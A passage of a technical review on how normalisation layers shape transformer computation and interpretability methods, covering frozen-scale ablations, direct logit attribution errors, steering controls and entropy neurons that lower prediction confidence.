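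The opposition depends directly on the preceding write. When Patrawala and colleagues lengthened one layer's write in the input to the next, the next layer opposed it more strongly, roughly in proportion. But they concluded that blindness to the stream's length is not a sufficient cause. The correction seemed selective, reversing some directions almost entirely while reinforcing others, whereas a general overshoot should lead to a general reduction. The pattern also persisted in Gemma 2, which normalises both the input and output of each attention and MLP layer, and in OLMo 2, which normalises only the output. OLMo 2 is the better test because its layers read the stream at full length, whereas Gemma 2's layers are still blind to that length, even though their writes are more regular.

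*Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) casts doubt on the first reason but supports the conclusion with a different cause. Most recent models have gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies its reading by a gate value. The usual gate functions are slightly negative when the gate is closed, so a closed gate still passes on a small negative multiple of the reading. Many neurons write in roughly the direction they read from, so together their closed gates subtract part of almost anything in the stream. The next MLP reduced the preceding layer's write at another token by at least as much as that layer's write at the same token, so the effect is not specific to the same token's write.

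They then continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small gated model, while gradually removing the negative part of the gate function. The average cosine between neighbouring layers, measured over the range of depth where the effect usually appears, rose from −0.184 to +0.021. After the same training with the gate function unchanged, it was −0.170. This is strong evidence that closed gates cause most of the opposition in this model. Scale still affects how strong the opposition is. If the stream doubled in length and kept its direction, the MLP would respond half as strongly to the same small write.

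### Interference between separate kinds of information

A shared divisor also creates a problem for attention heads that need only one kind of information. Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, use the example of a model that has seen "Harry Potter" earlier in a text and must complete a second "Harry". One attention head first has to find the previous token, for which it needs positions but not the identity of the words. If the stream holds the position, the token's type and the previous token's type in separate subspaces, a linear map can pick out the position exactly. After normalisation, the same map gives

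$$\frac{x_{\text{pos}}}{\lVert x_{\text{pos}}+x_{\text{type}}+x_{\text{prev}}\rVert},$$

which depends on all three. They prove that pre-norm avoids this interference only if the part of the stream in each subspace always has the same length and the subspaces are at right angles to each other. Each part then lies on a sphere of its own. This costs one degree of freedom per subspace, because a part of fixed length can vary only in direction.

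The interference can also spread to other tokens through attention. A head scores each token by the dot product of a query vector from the current token and a key vector from the token it might attend to. A longer stream at the current token divides all the scores by the same number, which spreads attention more evenly but cannot change their order. A longer stream at another token shrinks only that token's key. For instance, if two tokens score 30 and 27, the first gets 95% of the attention. If a write elsewhere in the first token's stream shrinks its key by 11%, its score falls to 26.7 and the second token gets more attention. Menary and colleagues call such a switch "circuit collapse". The longer stream also shrinks the token's value vector, so the head receives it at reduced strength even if it still attends most to the same token.

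In small transformers trained to do addition, adding 1% random noise to the lengths of the query, key and value vectors in all layers reduced accuracy by at least 10%. Most of the damage came from heads that spread their attention over several tokens, while heads focused on one token were little affected by noise of this size. At 11% noise, 1% of the focused heads' attention patterns switched to another token. In two variants of the model, noise of only 7.5% and 5.5% caused the same rate of switching.

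The experiment added noise artificially, so it measures sensitivity to interference but does not show that interference occurs. In the undisturbed model, 90% of the streams that a head attended to had lengths within 20% of the head's median. This variation is much larger than the 1% noise that caused the damage, so most of it presumably does not act like random noise. A trained model may have learned to allow for it, as Menary and colleagues expect on familiar inputs.

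### Changing the length without the direction

Vardhan and Teja (2026) compared changes in the stream's length with changes in its direction in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*. In Pythia-410M, a 24-layer LayerNorm model, they either rescaled the stream or turned it in a random direction at every token in layers 8 to 15, moving it the same distance in both cases. Stream lengths in these layers are typically 15 to 25.

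At a distance of 1, turning the stream raised the prediction loss by 0.368, while rescaling it raised the loss by 0.009, as one would expect from normalisation. But rescaling had the larger effect on grammar. At a distance of 5, it reduced accuracy at choosing the correct verb form from 89.5% to 69.1%, while turning reduced accuracy only to 87.9%.

To trace the damage, they replaced the outputs of either the attention layers or the normalisation layers in the disturbed run with those from the undisturbed run. Restoring the attention outputs recovered 28% of the increase in loss from turning and 15% of that from rescaling. Restoring the normalisation outputs recovered 14% and 30%, respectively. They conclude that direction mainly guides attention, while length adjusts the intensity of processing through LayerNorm. But LayerNorm immediately removes a change in overall length, so the damage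 from rescaling must begin when a layer adds an output of normal length to the rescaled stream. The restoration results are compatible with this, because later normalisation layers then receive the altered mixture.

Two other models gave mixed results. In OPT-1.3B, which also uses LayerNorm, turning again damaged the loss more than rescaling did, but restoring attention helped more after rescaling (34%) than after turning (27%). At small distances in TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses RMSNorm, rescaling did about five times as much damage as turning. Vardhan and Teja suspect that the type of normalisation explains the difference, but overall length doesn't affect the output of either type, and the models differ in many other ways. The experiments show that the balance between old and new writes can matter a lot, but not that length has the same role in every transformer.

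### Gain control in looped transformers

Looped transformers apply the same block of layers again and again, which makes the effect of scale on later computation easier to study. Buehlmaier (2026), in *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*, examined a small LayerNorm variant of *Parcae* (2026), a looped architecture designed to keep the stream from exploding. In each iteration the model keeps a fraction $a$ of its state $h$, called the carry, and adds the block's output:

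$$h_{t+1}=a\,h_t+f(h_t,e),$$

where $e$ is the encoded input. If the state settles, it settles where $f(h,e)=(1-a)h$, so its length is the length of the block's output divided by $1-a$. Normalisation keeps the output at a similar length whatever the state, so a larger carry means a longer state.

A longer state makes the block less sensitive. In one model with random weights and 32 dimensions, raising the carry from 0.3 to 0.95 made the settled state about 17 times as long. The largest factor by which the block could magnify a small change in the state fell from 1.63 to 0.12. In a more direct test, Buehlmaier multiplied the block's input by factors as small as 0.003. The block's sensitivity rose as high as 981, but sensitivity multiplied by the smallest standard deviation at any token stayed between 2.2 and 4.2, so sensitivity was close to inversely proportional to the normalisation scale.

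This gain control did not by itself guarantee stability. The sum of the carry and the block's sensitivity is an upper limit on how much a disturbance can grow in one iteration. This limit approached 1 as the carry rose but never fell below 1. Disturbances eventually died out in every model that settled, but at each carry, one or two of the ten random initialisations had not settled after 20,000 iterations.

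Trained weights can also depend on the scale. A model trained with a carry of about 0.5 copied a symbol across six positions perfectly, but setting its carry to zero after training reduced accuracy to 14%. Most models trained with no carry from the start learned the task. So the first model did not need the carry as a memory, but removing it took away both stored information and the scale to which the weights had adapted.

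In an ordinary pre-norm transformer the carry is effectively 1, so nothing in the architecture makes old writes fade. The division also affects training. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out that gradients passing back through the normalisation shrink in proportion to the stream's length.

### Where the normalisation sits

The placement of the normalisation determines whether a component can change the scale at which other components' signals arrive. In the table, $N$ is the normalisation and $f$ is an attention or MLP layer.

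| Placement | Update | Effect of a large write on other signals |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | $x+f(N(x))$ | Every later layer reads them more weakly while the write remains |
| Post-norm | $N(x+f(x))$ | The next normalisation shrinks them in the stream itself |
| Input and output (Gemma 2) | $x+N(f(N(x)))$ | As in pre-norm, but the output gain limits the write's length |
| Output only (OLMo 2) | $x+N(f(x))$ | Later layers read them at full strength |
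| Pre-norm with query-key normalisation | $x+f(N(x))$, with queries and keys normalised again | Later layers read them more weakly, except in computing attention scores |

Post-norm normalises the old stream and the new write together, as *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) describes, so late writes do not lose influence as they would in a growing stream, but old content fades faster than in pre-norm. If 12 successive writes are each half as long as the initial stream and at right angles to everything before them, the original content keeps 50% of its relative length in pre-norm but only 26% in post-norm.

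All the heads in an attention layer, or all the neurons in an MLP layer, contribute to the same output, so normalising that output gives them another shared divisor. A neuron that writes a very long vector shrinks what the other neurons in its layer add to the stream. In OLMo 2 this divisor replaces the shared one at the layer's input, but the logits still share a divisor in any model that normalises the stream before the unembedding. The limit on each write's length is also loose. Figliolia and Millidge note that training usually exempts the gains from weight decay, so they can grow.

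Query-key normalisation divides each query and key by its own length after the head's linear maps. Any factor that the earlier normalisation applied to the whole vector then cancels, provided there are no bias terms. A write that the head's query and key maps send to zero can therefore no longer affect where the head attends, but it still shrinks the values and the MLP inputs. Menary and colleagues tested an alternative that normalises queries, keys and values only after the linear maps, which protects the values too. It did about as well as pre-norm on familiar addition problems (91.0% against 91.4%) but worse on the hardest unfamiliar ones (46.8% against 66.7%).

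Other remedies control growth without separating the signals. *LayerRoPE* (2026) lists several, including LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies each normalised input by a factor that falls with depth. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that normalises both inputs and outputs but still needs to rescale its stream, dividing it by the square root of the number of writes so far. This division keeps values manageable, but it shrinks every write in the stream equally, so a component that dominated the normalisation scale before still dominates it afterwards.

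## How can one tell that an effect runs through the normalisation scale?

Removing a component can change a logit by removing the component's write along that logit's readout direction, by changing the normalisation divisor, or by doing both. The two effects can oppose each other, so the size of the change alone is not enough to identify the cause. Researchers separate the effects by holding the divisor fixed, examining the weights, comparing the component's write with random ones, and removing single directions from the stream.

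### Holding the divisor fixed

The frozen-scale test recalculates the output after an ablation but keeps the old divisor. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, applied it to neurons in the last MLP layer, whose writes pass through only the final normalisation and the unembedding. Let $x$ be the final stream, $n$ the neuron's activation, $\bar n$ its average over a sample of text, and $w$ its output weights. Mean ablation changes the stream to

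$$x' = x + (\bar n - n)\,w.$$

The total effect (TE) is the average absolute change in the prediction loss $L$ when the model normalises $x'$ as usual. The direct effect (DE) is the same quantity with the divisor from the intact run:

$$\mathrm{TE}=\mathbb E\,\Bigl|L\bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(x)\bigr)-L\bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(x')\bigr)\Bigr|$$

$$\mathrm{DE}=\mathbb E\,\Bigl|L\bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(x)\bigr)-L\Bigl(W_U\Bigl(\gamma\odot\frac{x'-\mu(x')\mathbf 1}{\sigma(x)}+\beta\Bigr)\Bigr)\Bigr|$$

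Here $W_U$ is the unembedding. The mean $\mu$ can change freely, because subtracting it is linear and does not let one component rescale another. The mediated share is $1-\mathrm{DE}/\mathrm{TE}$, where $\mathrm{DE}$ is the direct effect and $\mathrm{TE}$ the total effect. A share near 1 means almost all of the effect disappears when the divisor is held fixed. On 25,600 tokens of web text, the total and direct effects differed a lot for six suspected entropy neurons but not significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons.

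The share is not a true proportion, because both effects are absolute values. In the table below, the stream with the component present is (3, 4, 12, 0). Its RMS is 6.5, so the reading for the first coordinate is 0.46. Each row shows the effect of removing a different write, measured as the change in that reading.

| Write removed | Reading with new scale | Reading with old scale | TE | DE | 1 − DE/TE |
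|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 12, 0) | 1.20 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 12, 0) | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| (2, 0, 12, 0) | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.31 | −12 |

The write in the last row supports the reading directly but suppresses it through the scale. These effects nearly cancel, so the share falls to −12, even though the change of scale alone raises the reading by 0.33. If the scale's contribution were twice the direct one and opposite in sign, the share would be zero, as it is for a component that doesn't change the scale. Reporting signed effects for each token avoids this confusion.

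Alternatively, one can measure the indirect effect by dividing the intact stream by the scale from the ablated run. Stolfo and colleagues decided against this because a neuron that strongly boosts one token also lengthens the stream, so it could score highly without being mainly a gate.

The choice of ablation matters too. If a neuron has an activation of 10 and an average of 8, zero ablation removes its whole write but mean ablation removes only a fifth. Mean ablation can therefore miss a component that writes nearly the same long vector at every token, even if that vector dominates the scale. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, treat the usual ablations as different doses of one intervention. They take two matched prompts with opposite answers and call the midpoint of the component's two activations $m$ and their difference $\Delta$. Replacing the activation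 with $v$ then gives a dose of

$$\lambda=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}.$$

The dose scales the difference between a component's activations on two prompts. A dose of 1 leaves the activations unchanged, 0 removes the difference between them, and −1 swaps them. Zero and mean ablation correspond to doses that vary from prompt to prompt. The dose measures a signal, not a length, but the same problem affects the normalisation divisor, which two ablations of one component can change by very different amounts.

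### Which divisors to hold

For a neuron in the last layer, there is only one divisor to hold fixed. A write from an earlier layer passes through many normalisations, and holding the last divisor fixed tests only that one. *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) held the final divisor fixed in a Qwen2.5 and a Llama 3.2 model and left the internal normalisation layers to work as usual. The effect under study stayed positive in one model and negative in the other, so the final scale cannot determine its sign, but the earlier scales remain untested.

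*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) instead fixed every normalisation divisor in GPT-2 Small to test whether rescaling explains why "backup" attention heads contribute more when the main heads are ablated. It recorded the divisors in an intact run and reused them in the ablated runs. The backups kept 81% of their extra contribution, so rescaling can hardly be the main cause. Fixing the means as well made little difference to how well the method identified the backups.

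Freezing a scale in the middle of a network gives later layers vectors of a length they would never otherwise receive. In the example above, RMSNorm always produces a vector of length 2, but dividing (3, 4, 0, 0) by the old scale of 6.5 produces one of length 0.77. This is harmless at the final normalisation, since only the linear unembedding follows. At earlier normalisations, the vector goes into neurons and attention heads, which may respond oddly to it.

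This makes some results hard to interpret. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) set the four largest coordinates to zero at the input of each full-attention layer and compared two versions of the normalised vector,

$$\frac{\Gamma Px}{R(Px)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\Gamma Px}{R(x)},$$

where $P$ deletes the coordinates, $R$ is the divisor and $\Gamma$ applies the gain. On four question-answering and information-extraction benchmarks, a model with 340 million parameters averaged 4.5% with the ordinary divisor and 15.2% with the frozen one. A larger model went the other way, from 28.9% to 22.3%. In the small model, it seems that part of the damage came from amplifying the remaining coordinates, while in the larger one this amplification made up for some of the loss. However, the two models may also differ in how well they cope with unusually short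 inputs.

*Hypothesis Generation and Semantic Attribution in Inverse Perturbation Modeling* (2026) uses a gentler replacement. It swaps each LayerNorm for its linear approximation around the intact state $u_*$,

$$\mathrm{LN}(u_*)+J\,(u-u_*),$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian. This version still responds to changes of scale as a gradient would, and leaves out only the curvature. For a write at right angles to the stream, the curvature is the whole effect, so comparing this version with the real LayerNorm isolates what gradients miss. In that study's own network it made little difference. Removing the curvature reduced the squared discrepancy between the effect of full deletion and conductance, a gradient-based measure of influence, only from 0.704 to 0.691.

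### Checking the weights

A component can act purely through the scale only if its write largely misses the readouts. For the unembedding, a researcher can check this from the weights alone, using a singular value decomposition, $W_U=U\Sigma V^{\top}$. The columns of $V$ are directions in the stream at right angles to each other, and the singular values in $\Sigma$ give the factor by which the unembedding magnifies each one. The $k$ directions with the smallest singular values span the effective null space. With those directions as the columns of $V_0$, the null-space fraction of a write along $w$ is

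$$f=\frac{\lVert V_0^{\top}w\rVert}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

Stolfo and colleagues used $k=12$ for GPT-2 Small, whose stream has 768 dimensions and whose singular values drop sharply to almost zero at around the 755th. They used $k=40$ for Llama 2 7B, which has 4,096 dimensions. For a random direction, the fraction would be about $\sqrt{k/d}$, or 0.13 in the first model and 0.10 in the second. The neurons with the highest fractions, which are computed from the weights, also had the largest mediated shares in the frozen-scale test.

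A high fraction is easy to overinterpret. Because $f$ compares lengths, not squared lengths, a neuron with $f=0.9$ still has a component outside the null space that is 44% as long as the whole write. The fraction also depends on $k$. A sharp drop in the singular values gives a fairly natural place to set $k$, but the choice is arbitrary if they decline gradually. Even a neuron whose weights lie entirely in the null space has no effect if it never fires.

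The fraction can also be low for a write that barely affects the prediction. Raising every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, but the unembedding does not map such a write to zero. Stolfo and colleagues therefore also measured how much a write's effect varies across the vocabulary:

$$\mathrm{LogitVar}(w)=\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{W_U\,w}{\lVert W_U\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}\right),$$

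where $\lVert W_U\rVert$ stands for the length of each token's row, taken separately. They looked for neurons with long output weights and a low variance.

Under LayerNorm, the all-ones direction passes the weight test but is useless as a gate. The unembedding maps it exactly to zero once the centring is folded in, but a write along it does not change the divisor, so the write must be centred before the calculation. Looking for unused directions in the normalised activations has a similar problem, because LayerNorm always has one, the direction of the reciprocal gains. *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (2026) shows that the gains in RMSNorm force no such direction.

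The weight test is harder to use in the middle of a model, where it needs a null space that all the heads or neurons in a layer share.

### Logging the scale and comparing random writes

The weights cannot show how much a component changes the scale on real text. To find out, one can record the divisor at each token with and without the component's write $c$. The ratio

$$g=\frac{\sigma(x-c)}{\sigma(x)}$$

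is the factor by which the write multiplies every orthogonal readout at that normalisation. If it is 0.98, the write weakens such readouts by 2% and no more.

Only ratios of lengths within one layer are meaningful, because one could multiply the stream by a different number at each depth and adjust the rest of the network so that it computes the same function, as Mazaheri (2026) points out in *Gathered, Not Admitted*. When Mazaheri doubled the stream from layer 20 onwards in Qwen3.5-9B, with the necessary adjustments, no logit changed by more than 0.000014. In steering experiments, researchers add a vector to the stream to change a model's behaviour. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) avoids the scaling problem by setting the length of this vector to a fixed fraction of the stream's length, which is the ratio $\rho$ in the gain formula.

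The usual control in such experiments is a random vector of the same length. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared intended and random vectors at 109 settings. The intended vectors moved behaviour in the desired direction by 0.124 on average, and the random ones by 0.001, so length alone cannot explain the effect. A stricter control matched the vectors by how much they disturbed the model's output on unrelated prompts, and the intended vectors still did much better.

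If a random write does as well as the candidate, that is evidence for gating, because a component that works only through the scale should be replaceable by any other write with the same effect on the divisor. But a random write of the same length may change the divisor by a different amount. A write as long as the stream reduces an orthogonal reading to 71% of its original value when it is at right angles to the stream and to 58% at 60 degrees, but leaves the reading unchanged at 120 degrees. Random directions in a stream with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to a right angle. Adjusting the random write's length until the recorded divisor matches is therefore a better test, although no length will work if the candidate amplifies other signals. A random write also adds a little along every readout, and drawing it from the effective null space avoids this.

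Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, found that drawing random directions with the same covariance as the stream fails as a way to match the angle in models with massive activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, a single dimension held 59% of the stream's variance, so nearly all the random directions lined up with it and were no longer a useful comparison.

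Reblitz-Richardson also describes a claim that failed a length-matched control. In an earlier experiment, steering Llama-3.1-8B along a "harmfulness" direction had switched 23% of its replies between complying and refusing. In the repeat, the harm direction switched no replies, whether the added vectors were half as long as the stream or equally long. Random directions pushed the margins between complying and refusing towards zero and switched many replies whose margins had been small. A larger divisor would also shrink the margins, but it could not reverse them, so the random vectors must have changed the computation in other ways too.

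Another check is to vary the size and sign of the write. At a linear readout, a direct effect doubles when the write doubles and reverses when the write reverses. The scale effect of a write at right angles to the stream is the same for either sign, and for short writes it roughly quadruples when the write doubles. The scale effect also shrinks the gaps between all the logits by the same factor, while a direct effect favours some tokens over others.

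### Removing a direction

Directional ablation tests whether a model needs a particular direction. With $r$ as a vector of length 1, it replaces the stream with

$$x' = x - r\,(r\cdot x).$$

Removing a direction $r$ also shortens the stream, so the normalisation layer divides by a smaller number. If $r$ accounts for a share $s$ of the stream's squared length, every readout orthogonal to $r$ increases by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-s}$. These readouts grow by 0.5% when $s$ is 1% and by 41% when $s$ is 50%, and they more than triple when $s$ is 90%. The smaller divisor alone can therefore strengthen another signal, which a researcher might mistake for evidence that a later component had used the removed direction to inhibit that signal.

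To restore the original scale, one can divide $x'$ by the old divisor $\sigma(x)$, or add the missing length $|r\cdot x|$ back at right angles to $x'$, along a direction that the next layer does not read. Stretching $x'$ back to its original length does not work, because the next normalisation cancels the stretching. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compares steering with and without restoring the stream's length. In a pre-norm model, restoring the length leaves the next layer's input unchanged, so the comparison tests the balance between the stream and later writes.

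Removing a random direction as a control cannot rule out an effect through the normalisation scale, because an average random direction holds only a fraction $1/d$ of the stream's squared length, so removing it hardly changes the divisor. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used this control. Removing a fitted direction at every layer reduced the number of derailed responses out of 50 from 21 to 9 in one run and from 23 to 5 in another, while removing a random direction instead left 19 and 23.

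Some studies match the amount removed. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) does so for the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the stream down into many learned directions. It adds random features to the control until their combined write is as long as the target's, within a tolerance $\tau$:

$$\Bigl|\,\lVert \mathrm{Dec}(a_{\text{rand}})\rVert-\lVert \mathrm{Dec}(a_{\text{target}})\rVert\,\Bigr|\le\tau\,\lVert \mathrm{Dec}(a_{\text{target}})\rVert,$$

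where $\mathrm{Dec}$ turns feature activations back into a vector in the stream. This still does not match the scale. Removing all of the stream's component along $r$, with length $a$, reduces the squared length by $a^2$. Subtracting a vector of the same length at right angles to the stream increases it by $a^2$.

Editing a component's output weights to remove part of its write does not avoid the problem either. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that this gives the same result throughout the network as removing that part while the model runs. In both cases, later layers normalise a stream of a different length.

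### Why direct logit attribution misses the effect

Direct logit attribution splits a logit into one contribution per component. It divides each write by the final scale that the model computed for the whole stream, then multiplies by the unembedding. For a folded readout $r$, the contribution of a write $c$ is $r\cdot c/\sigma(x)$. The contributions add up to the logit, apart from a constant, which makes the method convenient. However, removing $c$ from the final stream changes the logit by

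$$\frac{r\cdot x}{\sigma(x)}-\frac{r\cdot(x-c)}{\sigma(x-c)}=\frac{r\cdot c}{\sigma(x)}+r\cdot(x-c)\left[\frac1{\sigma(x)}-\frac1{\sigma(x-c)}\right].$$

Direct logit attribution gives only the first term on the right, because it reuses the stored scale. It therefore assigns zero to an orthogonal write, however much that write changes the divisor. In the four-dimensional example, the write of 12 would score zero, although removing it raises the reading from 0.46 to 1.2.

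Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, using the correct next token's logit on 1,000 passages of 512 tokens. They call the left-hand side of the equation the direct effect because no later layer comes between the write and the logits. Unlike the direct effect in the frozen-scale test, it includes the change of scale. The average error was 49% of the average size of this effect, with a 95% interval of 30% to 66%. It was 58% after ordinary fine-tuning and zero in a version fine-tuned to work with constant divisors.

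The zero follows from the algebra, because the second term vanishes when the divisor is fixed. The 49% is the real finding, but it applies to single logits. This error includes a part shared by all the logits, which cancels in the softmax, so the error in the difference between two logits could be larger or smaller.

Attribution with a fixed scale can differ in sign from a component's effect in the running model, as *Shared relations, specific choices* reports for one MLP layer and one attention layer. The scale may not be the reason, because the paper compared the attribution with a measure that also includes effects through later layers.

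A different error arises in models that normalise each block's output. Reblitz-Richardson added up the contributions of all components in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct to a direction linked to refusing requests. The total should have equalled the amount present in the stream, but it was 3.05 times as large. The calculation had used the heads' raw outputs, whereas OLMo 3 normalises an attention layer's combined output before adding it to the stream. The overshoot passed the original check, which only required the total to reach 90% of the true value. Reblitz-Richardson now requires a total between 90% and 110%.

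Multiplying each raw output by the factor that the block's normalisation applied brought the total to 0.9999 of the true value. This makes the sum correct, but each head's contribution is still calculated as if the divisor the heads share were fixed.

### What gradients include and leave out

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. Attribution patching estimates the result from a gradient, which is much cheaper when there are many components to test:

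$$\Delta\approx\nabla_a f(x_{\text{corrupt}})\cdot(a_{\text{clean}}-a_{\text{corrupt}}).$$

Here $f$ is the output of interest, and $a$ is the activation in the clean or the corrupted run. Baroni and colleagues tested whether normalisation is a major source of error in attribution patching, which seemed likely because the gradient vanishes along the stream's own direction. On 480 prompts in which GPT-2 Small had to complete a sentence with the right name, they patched the stream before each layer and compared the model with constant divisors to one with ordinary fine-tuning. Attribution patching was no more accurate without normalisation, with an average improvement per layer of −0.026 (standard deviation 0.082). Its errors on this task must come mainly from other non-linear steps, such as attention and the MLP neurons. However, replacing the whole stream is a large change, so the result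 may not carry over to patching one small component.

Ordinary gradients include part of the scale effect. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that they therefore understate a component's importance, because the other components' contributions grow when its write shrinks. The paper proposes treating $\sigma$ as a constant when computing gradients. This corrected gradient measures the component's direct contribution, while the ordinary gradient measures the effect of a small change to the running model. Neither captures the suppression caused by a long write at right angles to the stream.

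The exact gradient of a logit also fails as a direction to remove from the stream. Under RMSNorm it is orthogonal to the stream, so directional ablation leaves the stream unchanged, apart from a negligible difference due to the tiny constant in the denominator. Mazaheri confirmed this by automatic differentiation and instead used a static vector that leaves out the derivative of the final normalisation.

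In Mazaheri's experiment, Qwen3.6-27B had to identify the language of a passage and give the symbol listed for it in a table. Patching in the residual stream from a passage in another language often made the model answer with that language's symbol. Subtracting the static vector for the other language at layer 39 reduced the rate of these answers by 11 to 19 percentage points. Subtracting a random vector of the same length changed the rate by about one point at most.

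The random control does not match the scale, but another of Mazaheri's controls comes close. Removing the vectors for unrelated languages took out an average length of 9.6 and left the rate almost unchanged. Removing only the part of the target vector that it did not share with the other languages' vectors took out a length of 9.5 and reduced the rate by 13 to 21 points. Both removals shorten the stream by about the same amount, so the normalisation scale can hardly explain the difference in their effects.

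## Do language models use the final normalisation to lower their confidence?

Researchers have found one fairly clear case of ordinary language models using normalisation as a gate. A handful of neurons in the last MLP layer, called entropy neurons, increase the norm of the residual stream just before the final normalisation. This shrinks all the logits together and makes the prediction less confident. The evidence for entropy neurons is good in GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and Llama 2 7B and weaker in some other small models. There seems to be no evidence for them in the large models of 2025 and 2026.

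### Long weights with little effect on the logits

Katz and Belinkov (2023), in *VISIT*, came across such neurons while building a tool that draws a model's computation as a graph. They ran factual prompts through the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium. In each of the last six layers, at least one of the 4,096 neurons was among the 100 most active more than 85% of the time. Some of these neurons had exceptionally long output weights. Yet when Katz and Belinkov passed those weights through the unembedding, as if they were a final stream, the resulting probabilities were unusually close to uniform. They guessed that the neurons add a kind of constant bias to the stream, but did not test this by intervening on them.

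Weight decay penalises long weights, so a neuron that has them needs an explanation. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) therefore examined the neurons with the longest weights in a GPT-2 Medium model. Most simply fired at the beginning of a text. But the neuron with the 15th longest weights, in the last layer, had a more uniform effect across the vocabulary than any other neuron in the model. A last-layer neuron can affect only the logits, so its long weights seemed to serve no purpose unless it worked by changing the final normalisation's divisor.

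To test this, they fixed the neuron's activation at various values and compared it with 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Higher values raised the final normalisation scale steeply. They also raised the entropy of the prediction,

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i,$$

which is low when the model puts nearly all the probability $p_i$ on one token and high when it spreads it over many. The rank of the correct token hardly changed.

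A neuron one layer earlier wrote in nearly the opposite direction (cosine −0.886). Raising its activation had the reverse effect, lowering both the scale and the entropy. By the gain formula, a neuron's output can shorten the residual stream only if it points against a component already there. The model presumably keeps a sizeable component opposite to this neuron's output at many tokens, which would fit Katz and Belinkov's guess about a constant bias. GPT-2 Small has an even more pronounced pair of opposing neurons.

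Gurnee and colleagues point out that fixing a neuron's activation shows what the neuron can do, but not whether the model uses it that way on real text. They also saw cases where a higher activation of the entropy neuron lowered the entropy. This could happen at tokens where the residual stream already points opposite to the neuron's output, so that adding that output shortens the stream vector.

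### What a larger divisor does to a prediction

Suppose a model gives three candidate tokens the logits 4, 2 and 0, and a neuron doubles the normalisation scale, halving the logits to 2, 1 and 0. In the table, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

| Token | Logit | Probability | Loss if correct | Halved logit | Probability | Loss if correct |
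|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.87 | 0.14 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| B | 2 | 0.12 | 2.14 | 1 | 0.24 | 1.41 |
| C | 0 | 0.02 | 4.14 | 0 | 0.09 | 2.41 |

The ranking stays the same, but the probability of the top token falls from 0.87 to 0.67 and the entropy rises from 0.44 to 0.83. Dividing all the logits by the same number is equivalent to raising the temperature, except that a neuron can do it at some tokens and not at others.

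Halving the logits lowers the model's confidence, which raises the loss slightly if A is correct and reduces it by 1.7 if C is correct. Whether this lowers the average loss depends on how often the model is right. If only A or B ever came next, halving the logits would lower the average loss whenever A was correct less than 74% of the time. When Gurnee and colleagues raised the neuron's activation, the loss sometimes rose and sometimes fell, depending on whether the model had been too confident or not confident enough.

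A reduction of this size requires a long write. A write at right angles to the stream must be 1.7 times as long as the stream to halve the logits, and a write half as long as the stream lowers them by only 11%. This would explain why the neurons have such long weights. In models with LayerNorm, the ranking of the logits can also change a little, because the learned bias adds a fixed amount to each logit after the division.

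### Where entropy neurons write

Stolfo and colleagues provided the missing evidence from ordinary text. They used the frozen-scale test described earlier, which distinguished six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small from random neurons. For some of the six, holding the normalisation divisor fixed removed nearly all of the effect.

They also explained how a neuron with such long weights can have almost no direct effect on the logits. In GPT-2 Small, the unembedding maps about a dozen directions in the stream, the effective null space, to practically no change in the logits, and the output weights of all six neurons lie almost entirely within this space. One would expect every direction to affect some logit, since the unembedding turns 768 dimensions into 50,257 logits. Training has therefore preserved both a part of the stream that barely affects the logits and neurons that write to it with long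 weights, despite weight decay. This is hard to explain if the writes do nothing.

In Llama 2 7B, Stolfo and colleagues found a distinct group of last-layer neurons that write mostly into the unembedding's weakest directions. Ablating these neurons changed the prediction's entropy considerably but seldom changed the top token. The normalisation scale accounted for about 80% of the effect of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in Gemma 2B and two Pythia models, where the neurons seem to act mainly by changing particular logits directly. Baroni and colleagues ablated the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium and found that entropy changed far more than loss. The neurons lose this function in a model without normalisation.

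Dropout, a training method that randomly sets some activations to zero, may explain the difference between models. It favours storing information redundantly, which could leave some directions of the unembedding unused. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in whether dropout was applied to the residual stream. The unembedding's singular values were generally lower in the version with dropout, and the gap was widest for about the ten smallest. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and it concerns the null space, not the neurons that might use it.

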